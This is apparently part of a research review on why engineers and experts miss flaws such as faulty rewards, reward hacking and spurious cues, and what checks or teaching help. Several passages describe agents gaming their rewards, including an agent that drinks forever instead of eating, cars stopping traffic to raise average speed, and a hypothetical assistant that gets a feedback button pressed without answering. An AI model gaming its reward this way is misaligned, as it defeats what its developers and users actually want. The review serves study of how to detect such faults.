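The checklists made no significant difference. With about 40 reviewers in each group, the margin of error on a comparison is around 20 percentage points, so a useful benefit could have gone undetected. Some reviewers also ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing. A checklist can't supply missing knowledge either. For example, one reviewer who had a checklist still judged MD5 to be a good choice.

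### Knowing and noticing

An earlier experiment separated people who didn't know about a flaw from people who weren't looking for it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them software developers, code for managing employees' holidays. The code came in two versions, both of which failed to check what users typed in. One let an attacker type part of a database command where the program expected an employee number, and the database would run it. This flaw, SQL injection, appears in any textbook on the subject. The other let a user gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number, a trick with no famous example.

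The researchers first asked reviewers to read the code without mentioning security. They then said that it contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and invited reviewers who had missed it to look again.

| Result | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Negative number (66 reviewers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed unprompted | 65% | 21% |
| Noticed only after the warning | 16% | 11% |
| Missed both times | 19% | 68% |

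The middle row is the clearest sign of unused knowledge, since its reviewers could find the flaw but hadn't. The bottom row is harder to interpret because it mixes people who lacked the knowledge with people who still weren't paying attention to the right lines.

Everyone who reread the code had been warned first, so some of the improvement might come from reading it twice. But the code also contained an ordinary bug, and no one who had missed that bug found it on the second reading. The warning seems to have directed reviewers' attention towards security without making them more careful in general. It could also mislead them, as eight people who never found the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. An engineer told that something is wrong with a training run might likewise find a harmless data error and stop there.

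The two flaws have the same cause and much the same fix, yet reviewers were three times as likely to notice the better-known one, SQL injection, without prompting. Many had apparently learned what SQL injection looks like without learning to distrust unchecked input. This supports the worry that teaching tied to particular examples trains people to look for too narrow a set of signs. It doesn't show that a separate course on general principles would do better, and Braz and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that teachers should use more concrete attack scenarios because people remember them. Perhaps students need several scenarios that look different but share a cause.

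Reviewers who had taken a security course or training were more likely to find the SQL injection, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics across both flaws. The adjusted estimate is too imprecise to be much use, because it is compatible with anything from courses cutting the odds of detection by more than half to quadrupling them.

Two self-reported habits predicted detection better: considering vulnerabilities when writing their own code, and reviewing code often. This fits the view behind Harvard's modules that habit matters more than exposure. However, reviewers rated their habits after the review, when they already knew the study was about security. Careful programmers may also be more likely both to form these habits and to spot flaws.

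The same gap between knowing and doing appears when people write code. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) watched 20 computer science students write code to store users' passwords. Braz and colleagues summarise that study together with a follow-up, covering 40 students in total. None of the 20 students whose task description didn't mention security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 whose instructions asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security.

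The 12 suggest that students have knowledge they tend not to use unless someone asks for it. The other eight either didn't know how or got it wrong. The samples are small, but the true rate among students who had no prompt is unlikely to be much above 14%. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that freelance developers also ignored security unless prompted, and held an even wider range of misconceptions than the students. It also found that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice, so they had no reason to check.

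### How a target can narrow attention

The students did what the task asked. An engineer whose task is to raise a score may do the same.

In an experiment by Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher (2020), students analysed a dataset whose points formed a picture of a gorilla. Students who had a specific hypothesis to test were less likely to see the gorilla. Recognising a gorilla takes no technical knowledge, so a lack of training can't explain why they missed it. More likely, they ran the calculation that tested their hypothesis and saw no need to look at the data in other ways.

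A target metric could narrow attention in the same way. The engineer responsible for the customer assistant believes it is improving and has a metric that seems to test this. When the metric rises, her belief seems confirmed, and she has no obvious reason to read the transcripts. This is an inference, because Yanai and Lercher studied hypotheses, not training metrics. A metric might narrow attention even more, since the engineer wants it to rise, whereas the students had no stake in their hypothesis.

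The code reviews offer some support for the inference. One reviewer who missed the leaked password said they had been concentrating on the code's structure and readability. In ordinary work, few reviewers seem to concentrate on security. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

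But a narrow focus can help. The reviewers who did best in the 2022 experiment had a narrower goal than the others, and it happened to match the planted flaws. An engineer looking for reward hacking may therefore catch more of it but be less likely to notice that nobody is logging the assistant's refunds. These experiments didn't measure that trade-off properly, but reviewers kept missing the ordinary bug, which suggests that the trade-off exists.

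### A surprise test after debiasing training

Safety teaching is meant to produce engineers who remember to look for faults on their own, because other people may not think to remind them. A field experiment in a business school tested something close to this.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, trained graduate students at HEC Paris to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Students spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a video game in which they searched for a missing neighbour and faced situations that usually produce biased decisions. At the end of each level, the game explained the biases, gave players feedback on their choices and set practice problems.

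In a regular class, students also had to solve a business case with no apparent connection to the game, which only some of them had already played. Each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The potential winnings made racing attractive as long as the engine was unlikely to fail. But it was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather, which students could see clearly only by comparing two graphs with different scales. The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

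Of the 108 untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 trained students, so trained students were about 19% less likely to make the worse choice. (*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reported 29% in 2019, but the journal society's current abstract gives 19%, which fits the raw figures.) The benefit did not clearly fade. Among students trained within the previous 11 days, 57% raced, compared with 63% of those trained six or seven weeks earlier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

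Students picked their own training dates, so better decision-makers may have signed up for earlier sessions. The result held after adjustment for grades and other characteristics, and also among students who trained within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike. In that group, 48% of trained students raced, against 73% of those not yet trained. Selection could still explain the result, but that looks less likely.

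It is less clear that trained students noticed more. Sellier and colleagues had coders rate how far each student's written reasons took account of temperature, the decisive clue, and found no difference between the groups. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07 for untrained students) but not significantly more arguments against it. The training seems to have made them less inclined to argue for the tempting option without making them better at spotting its flaw. Similar training might make the engineer slower to treat a rising score as proof of success. That would help if it led her to read the transcripts, but she would still have to recognise the problem in them.

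Every student also got a case in which withdrawing was the right answer. Without a version in which the engine was sound, it is hard to know whether training improved students' judgement or just made them cautious. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the effect, but including a safe version would have been a stronger test.

Replication is the larger problem. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) acknowledges that its finding rests on one field experiment and needs repeating. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed studies that tested debiasing at least two weeks after the intervention or in a realistic new setting. It found 12 adequate studies, only one of which tested transfer to a new setting, and concluded that there was too little evidence to expect much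 improvement in real decisions.

In most of those studies, games did have lasting effects on tests of bias and worked better than videos. In experiments by Dunbar and colleagues (2017), a game was more effective than a professional training video, and playing longer or more than once helped. Immediate feedback was no better than delayed feedback. If the same is true of safety exercises, a lecturer could let students finish a training run before revealing that the model had cheated.

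### Phishing tests at a hospital system

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations to see who clicks. Staff are usually focused on their work rather than looking for fakes, so these tests measure unprompted detection, and on a larger scale than any classroom study can.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight months of simulated phishing tests in 2023 on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Every employee had to take a separate online security course once a year. The organisation also randomly divided staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked on a fake link saw a training page, and those in the control group saw only an error message. Security specialists call these pages "embedded" training, but they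 are closer to feedback after a mistake than to ethics lessons inside a technical course.

People who had just completed the annual course clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year before. Ho and colleagues treat this as evidence that the course didn't work. That is reasonable but not certain, because they had no group that had never taken the course and so would have missed a benefit that lasted for years. Other studies they review suggest that gains in security knowledge disappear within about one to five months, which makes such a benefit unlikely.

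The training pages helped only slightly. Staff in the four training groups had an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients fell for a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

One reason for the small benefit is that few people used the pages. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than others in the interactive groups. People who completed a static page didn't do better, though they should have if the difference arose only because careful people were more likely to finish. So interactive practice may help the minority who complete it.

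Ho and colleagues note that training had looked much better in laboratory studies, where people scored higher on quizzes afterwards and were better at sorting real emails from fakes. Someone sorting emails already knows that some are fake, a prompt that people at work don't get. The laboratory volunteers also spent much longer on the training, so the missing prompt only partly explains the weaker results at work.

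Other large workplace studies also found little or no benefit from training. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain and colleagues, followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that voluntary training after a click did not help. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more fake phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), by the same team, found a small improvement from training, but no more than from an email warning staff of the consequences of failing again. Ho and colleagues infer that training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), a large reproduction by Rozema and Davis, also found training ineffective.

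*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more positive. It followed more than 1,300 employees who got immediate feedback on simulated attacks, and reported that their susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. This fall is hard to interpret without an untrained group that received the same emails, because failure rates depend so much on how convincing each email is. Still, the company's feedback may have been better, or its staff may have paid more attention to it.

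Smaller experiments suggest that adding warnings or training people to pay attention might work better than only teaching facts about phishing. A table in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) includes a 63-person experiment in which teaching by an instructor helped only when people also saw a warning. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jensen and colleagues trained people either in rules for spotting phishing or in mindfulness, which means paying attention to what one is doing. Ten days later, a fake email asked for their university passwords. People trained in mindfulness were less likely to fall for it than people who had learned the rules or had no training, even though those who had learned the rules presumably knew more about phishing.

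### Which conditions would help in a training run?

Prompts have the strongest evidence. In the code review and password studies, an explicit instruction got people to use knowledge they already had, and the effects were large. Practice with feedback has the next strongest evidence, mainly because of the HEC experiment, though the weak results of training shown after people clicked a phishing link show that feedback does little if people close the page. General awareness has the weakest evidence. The annual security course is the fairest test of it here, and an engineer who once heard a lecture on reward hacking may be much like an employee who once watched a video on phishing.

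How much of this carries over depends on how similar the work is.

| Setting | Like a training run | Unlike a training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code review | A specialist checks technical work that seems to function | The whole fault is visible in a short piece of code |
| Password storage | The task leaves an important requirement unstated | There is a standard solution to look up |
| Gorilla in the data | An analyst has a specific question to answer | Anyone can recognise the surprise |
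| Racing case | A tempting story hides a warning in the data | The case supplies the relevant data and demands a decision |
| Phishing | Busy people get no warning at the moment of the test | Each decision takes seconds and needs little technical skill |

Code review is probably the closest match for finding a fault, and the racing case is probably the closest for testing whether training transfers. Neither requires anyone to decide what extra data to collect, as an engineer must do to expose misgeneralization, so effects in real projects could be smaller. None of the experiments compared embedded teaching with a separate course, so they help explain what either format would have to achieve but don't show which is better.

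The main results of the planted-fault studies also provide little evidence about false alarms, because every reviewer's code had a security flaw and every test email was fake. Suppose that 5 of a company's 100 training runs have a gamed reward and that engineers perform as the code reviewers did, catching 12% of faults without a prompt and 54% with one. The prompt would raise the expected catch from 0.6 faults to 2.7. If it also raised false alarms from 2% to 10% of the 95 sound runs, engineers would investigate about 12 runs instead of 2 or 3. The extra investigations would be well worth it if each took an hour of reading transcripts, but much less attractive if each meant stopping an expensive run.

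A prompt can't replace teaching, though, because it only helps people find faults they can already recognize. Two-thirds of the reviewers given code with the negative-number flaw missed it even after hearing that the code was vulnerable.

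## Why do machine learning experts miss faulty rewards and false cues, and what helps?

Experts write faulty rewards even for small problems whose rules they have in front of them. This seems to happen most often because they judge how good each situation is without working out how the points add up over time. False cues are hard to find because the data that would expose them is usually missing. In small studies, tools that check a reward against people's preferences helped experts choose and write better rewards. None of the studies compared these tools with teaching, so any comparison has to be indirect.

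### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people from four American research universities write rewards. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Some of them may not count as experts, since anyone who had passed a course covering reinforcement learning in depth could take part.

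Each participant had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink, and its goal is to be hungry on as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

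Participants chose a learning algorithm and wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Food and water changed corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and the reward had to work in any arrangement.

Booth and colleagues called a reward valid if an agent that maximised it would also avoid hunger as well as possible. When food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. When they were as far apart as possible, 14 (47%) were. The first 12 participants struggled so much that the researchers shrank the grid from 6 × 6 to 4 × 4 for everyone else. Of the remaining 18, 8 still wrote rewards that failed in the hardest layout.

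One participant reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that the worst was to be both, and that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was:

| The agent's state | Points per step |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

This ranking is sensible because an agent that has just had a drink is closer to a meal than a thirsty one. But the agent collects points on every step. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and, for simplicity, the agent eats one meal and then becomes thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food and 1.0 for the meal, then loses 9 on the way back, for a total of −5.3. If it keeps drinking at the water for the same 19 steps, it earns 19 × 0.3 = 5.7, so the agent stays there and never eats.

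Real trips vary because thirst arrives at random and the agent can keep eating until it does. But even a lucky 28-step trip with ten meals would earn only 3.7, while spending those 28 steps at the water would earn 8.4. Booth and colleagues confirmed that the best strategy under this reward is to drink indefinitely. Over 200 steps, the agent could score nearly 60 points while staying hungry, and an engineer who saw only the score might think the agent was doing well.

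Most participants (83%) ranked states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. They probably all knew that an agent tries to maximise its total reward, since courses on the subject teach this early. Like the students who could store passwords securely but didn't, they seem not to have used what they knew.

One participant said it was a mistake to give positive points for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect them at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant submitted a reward that gave 0.5 points for that state, and it failed when the food was far away. The remark may have come after the submission, since the researchers asked questions at the end. If it came before, the participant knew the principle but didn't apply it.

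Any of the available algorithms could have learned from a much simpler reward of one point for each step without hunger and nothing otherwise. But 97% of participants added "shaping", extra points meant to guide the agent towards the goal. Shaping is often useful in harder problems, where an agent may rarely reach the goal by chance, and participants may have added it out of habit from other work. They also had a reason to want fast learning, because a $10 bonus depended on their agent's cumulative performance.

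The study used one toy problem and a one-hour session, so the failure rate in real projects could be quite different. Experts would have more time to find mistakes but would lack a known measure of success. The researchers could say exactly what the agent should achieve in the grid world, but the designers of the customer assistant can't do that as easily, which is why they used the button.

### Why trial and error can miss the fault

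Designers usually test a reward by training an agent and watching what it does. In a separate survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. This method should catch an agent that does something absurd every time, but it is less reliable when the fault appears only in some conditions.

In the grid world, a third of the possible placements put food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained three agents therefore had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, so they probably tested many of these rewards in only one or two layouts.

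The agent's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents avoided hunger. They then changed how much the agents valued later rewards and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, close to none. In a smaller test, the same reward led to a score of about 232,000 over training with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. An engineer who sees an agent fail may therefore blame a sound reward for a problem with the algorithm.

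Participants seem to have been misled in this way. Booth and colleagues could assess 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had tried another reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because testing several rewards with three algorithms gives many chances for one to beat the final choice, and participants weren't necessarily choosing a reward for those algorithms. Still, some differences were very large. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

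A faulty reward can also look fine until the agent becomes capable enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for tasks such as managing traffic and controlling blood sugar. In five cases, more capable agents did worse at the real task, and in four of those the decline was sudden.

In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the motorway traffic never slowed down. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped cars were stuck. An engineer who had approved the reward after watching a small network would have had no warning that larger networks would behave this way.

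### Faulty rewards in published research

Peer review doesn't reliably catch these mistakes either. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals. For nine of the papers' reward functions, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score.

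A designer can easily set a penalty too low by accident. Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre and takes away three for a crash. A car that crashes five kilometres into a ten-kilometre trip scores 2, while a parked car scores 0. The designer may have thought three points was a severe penalty without comparing it with what a car could score before crashing.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash under each reward and still score better than a parked car. If a safe trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 100 and parking earns nothing, then ten safe trips and one crash add up to zero. A car that crashes slightly less often than this would score higher than one that never moves. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would, and still score better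 than a parked car.

A realistic penalty might teach a car that drives badly never to move, which could justify using a smaller one. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also acknowledge that one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, so real safety standards don't apply to it. Their estimates for human drivers are rough, but even a hundredfold error would not change the result.

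Knox and colleagues found that trial and error was also standard in designing rewards for autonomous driving. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted their rewards until the car behaved satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the rewards in these papers had no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer would notice a car that drove in circles to collect points. So watching the agent probably catches the most obvious faults.

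Standard teaching may contribute to the less obvious reward faults. Knox and colleagues point out that the main textbook on reinforcement learning gives only four paragraphs to designing a reward when there is no known measure of performance. A course that followed the book closely could teach students a lot about maximising rewards but very little about writing them. That is a good reason to cover reward design somewhere in a degree, though it doesn't favour either format.

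### When a language model writes the reward

Designers increasingly ask language models to write rewards. In a typical system, the model proposes several rewards as code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of these systems and reports that their rewards usually far surpass those written by people. The engineer's job then shifts from writing the reward to judging the result.

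The October 2026 paper shows that a high score can mislead. On a set of benchmark tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, and videos of the walking and crawling tasks show robots flailing. The researchers then wrote two simple routines by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These scored about as well, which suggests that the reference reward was at fault.

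Anyone who watched those videos would probably notice that something was wrong, but watching works better for some tasks than others. Human ratings of whether an agent had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on Meta-World, where robot arms do tasks such as pressing buttons. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where robots help patients, and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. A viewer can easily see whether a button has gone down but not how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch applied more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

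Only two people gave the ratings, and both co-wrote the paper. They agreed well on whether an agent had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Their judgment that nine gaits were strange is still convincing, because few people would mistake rocking in place for walking. Mistakes by the raters could partly explain the weaker correlations, though such mistakes would support the view that video is hard to judge.

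This complicates the advice to read the transcripts. If the customer assistant gave polite, confident and wrong answers, an engineer reading the transcripts would need to know the right answers or be able to look them up.

### False cues that no one suspects

A model can learn the wrong thing even when its reward is correct or its data is correctly labelled. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) recounts a 2018 study of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position varied slightly between hospitals, which helped the model tell them apart and predict how common pneumonia was at each. The token was useful only while these differences between the hospitals stayed the same.

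According to the 2024 paper, researchers typically investigate a false cue only when their test data shows the failure it causes. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the model will score well on both, and the researchers will have no obvious reason to look further.

The researchers in the X-ray study found the token with heat maps showing which parts of an image most affected the model's answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such tools help people who don't know what to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some of the models relied on a planted false cue. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that there might be such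 cues.

Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map, a score for how much named concepts (such as stripes) affected the prediction, or the training images that influenced it most. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would).

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
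| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to only 3, the middle of the scale. The only group that leaned towards rejecting it received both a warning and concept scores, which require someone to name the suspicious concept in advance.

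For people who saw only predictions, the warning lowered the median rating of the sound model and left the faulty model's at 4. Medians are crude, and with 16 conditions some one-point differences may be due to chance. But the contrast with code review is plausible. A warning helped code reviewers because the flaw was in the code they were reading, whereas a list of correct predictions may contain no sign of a false cue.

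The tools can also raise false alarms. In separate tests without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps often highlighted a tag in an image even when the model wasn't relying on it. An engineer who trusted the heat maps might spend time fixing a problem that didn't exist.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues, and offers a way to compare them. But a good score for a method would not show that an engineer using it would notice the cue. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes false cues as a significant challenge for current methods. It reports that sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features, show some promise with simple cues but often fail on data unlike the training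 data, which is where misgeneralization causes harm.

### Leaked test data

Test scores can also mislead because of data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. For example, an engineer might fill in missing values with averages from the whole dataset and only then set some of it aside for testing. Those averages carry some information from the test data into training, so the model's score will be too high.

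*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) found that leakage was common in public notebooks, which combine code with its results, and was often tedious or difficult to detect by hand. The mistake may depend on how data moves through many separate pieces of code, which software can trace automatically. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds such a check to a popular code editor. Three students who tried it were very satisfied, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether it helped them catch more leaks.

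*Who's the Leader?* (2025) comes closer to measuring detection in machine learning code. Novices received code with three planted errors, one of which was splitting the data without shuffling it first. They could use ChatGPT, and they did not know how many errors there were or which measures to focus on. But they knew their job was to find errors, so the study did not test whether they would notice them unprompted.

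In interviews for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), engineers complained that tutorials rely on "toy datasets" that leave people unprepared for real debugging. The complaint is plausible because clean datasets give students no practice in questioning their data. But a few interviews can't show that better exercises would have helped.

Language models can also review experiments, and *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether they could judge machine learning research with deliberately planted flaws. Three strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, all gave the right answer on 963 of 1,858 items (52%), and all three failed on 290 (16%). Newer models may do better. Some of the failures were due to the test, since people with graduate training in machine learning upheld the planted flaw in only 52 of the 79 failed items they reviewed. At this level, a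 model could be a useful second reviewer, but an engineer couldn't safely treat its approval as proof that an experiment was sound.

### Checking a reward against people's preferences

Engineers could catch many of the faulty rewards above with a simple test: adding up the points for a few possible outcomes and checking whether better outcomes score higher. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this test into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did from start to finish. A person ranks several trajectories, the computer ranks them by total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree.

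Nearly everyone would rank a safe arrival above a car that stays parked, and the parked car above a crash halfway through the journey. A reward like the seven that Knox and colleagues criticised would rank the crash above the parked car. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. It ranges from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for perfect agreement.

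The full formula allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The customer assistant's reward would produce ties, because every conversation earns either one point or none.

| Conversation | Person's ranking | Reward |
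| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant answers, and the customer presses the button | Best | 1 |
| The assistant answers, but the customer leaves without pressing it | Middle | 0 |
| The assistant gets the customer to press the button but never answers | Worst | 1 |

Both rankings place the first conversation above the second. They put the second and third in opposite orders, and the reward scores the first and third equally. P, Q and X are therefore all 1, and the coefficient is 0. From this, the engineer would conclude that the reward is no guide to what people want.

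However, the result depends on including the third conversation. Suppose the engineer replaced it with an ordinary failure, in which the assistant doesn't answer and the customer doesn't press the button. The rankings would then agree on two pairs and the reward would tie the third pair, giving 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The reward would look good because the engineer hadn't thought to include a conversation in which the assistant games it.

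Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied trajectories, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. These could reveal a trick that no one had imagined. In the hungry-agent grid, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, so the ranking need not take long. A more complicated task would probably need more trajectories.

### Did the coefficient help experts?

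In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry agent. Many of these rewards came from the participants in Booth and colleagues' study. Practitioners who saw only the two rewards and the expert's ranking of trajectories chose the better reward 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With the coefficient they were right 93% of the time, and with a chart as well, 95%.

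The paper's abstract describes this gain of 28 to 30 percentage points as a 41% increase in success, which is a relative figure. The gain varied from person to person, since three of the 11 chose perfectly without the coefficient, while six did no better than guessing.

Everyone could see the ranking and watch videos of the trajectories, so people without the coefficient could in principle have worked out the answer by adding up each trajectory's points by hand. Most of Booth and colleagues' participants had skipped that step, and the coefficient made it unnecessary. However, the study also provided a reliable "expert" ranking, taken from the known measure of success. In a real project, someone has to supply the ranking, and the coefficient will be misleading if that person ranks the trajectories badly.

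Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 saw the total reward for each trajectory, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

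This difference is large but uncertain. The published average and standard error for the group of five imply that one person's spacecraft landed almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have been roughly half as large. The coefficient also didn't make the work quick, as people who had it still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

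Engineers could also end up optimizing the coefficient itself. They could adjust the weights until the reward agreed with the ranking of every trajectory in the set and still have a reward that failed elsewhere. Keeping some ranked trajectories hidden until the end would be a sensible precaution, for the same reason that engineers set aside test data.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the coefficient to discard poor rewards for a racing game before training on them. A language model writes the rewards, and a model that interprets video supplies the preferences. The system starts with no preferences, so the coefficient can't screen any rewards in the first round. Later rounds depend on the video model's judgment, which could fail for the same reason human raters struggled with some of the robot videos.

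### Finding the test that reveals the fault

The coefficient checks a reward against existing trajectories. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a tool that looks for new situations to test. It treats the designer's reward as evidence of what she wants and keeps a range of other rewards that would also explain her choices so far. It then searches for a situation that would best distinguish between them. The designer watches what the agent does there and revises the reward if necessary.

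In the hungry-agent grid, it would make sense for such a tool to propose putting food and water in opposite corners. A reward that counts only steps without hunger makes the agent walk the long distance between them, while a reward for sitting by the water does not. A designer who had seen only short trips would then find out that her reward was bad.

He and Dragan tested the tool with 14 robotics experts from their university, who designed rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. The experts' final rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the tool chose the test situations than when the researchers chose them at random or picked the most crowded ones. The study was small, but it compared the tool with other ways of testing, which is a stricter comparison than with no testing at all.

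The crowded roads often repeated difficulties that the designer had already dealt with, which made them less useful as tests than they looked. One nearly empty road, with two other cars, exposed a reward that led to a crash. Engineers taught to "test hard cases" might therefore choose the wrong ones, unless they also learn to ask which cases they have not yet tested their reward on.

The tool can propose only situations that its simulator can produce. It would not suggest X-rays from a fourth hospital if the engineers had images from only three.

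### What could teaching add to a check?

The best results for checks look better than the best results for training. The coefficient raised correct choices by 28 percentage points, while the debiasing game for business students raised them by 13. But the comparison is unfair to the game, because its players had to apply a general lesson to an unfamiliar case weeks later, while people with the coefficient had a number on the screen that was almost the answer.

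How much teaching could help depends on whether people use the coefficient. In the study of choosing rewards, perfect teaching could have added at most 35 points for people without the coefficient and only 7 for people who had it. Teaching could have helped more in the landing task, where even the spacecraft designed with the coefficient missed the pad more than a third of the time.

A company can require engineers to run a check, but choosing the trajectories and ranking them sensibly still takes judgment, which teaching might improve. An engineer who has learned how measures can be gamed is more likely to include a conversation in which the assistant gets the button pressed without answering. Adding that one conversation lowered the coefficient from 0.82 to 0.

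Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks for a reward, including checking that it is higher for outcomes people clearly prefer, calculating how much risk it makes acceptable, and looking for outcomes that it leaves out or counts twice. A lecturer could teach the list in an ordinary reinforcement learning class, and a company could require written answers before each training run. Simply handing out the list may not be enough, since checklists made no clear difference in the code review experiments. Requiring a calculation might work better, because an engineer can't work out the score for a parked car without looking at what the reward gives points for.

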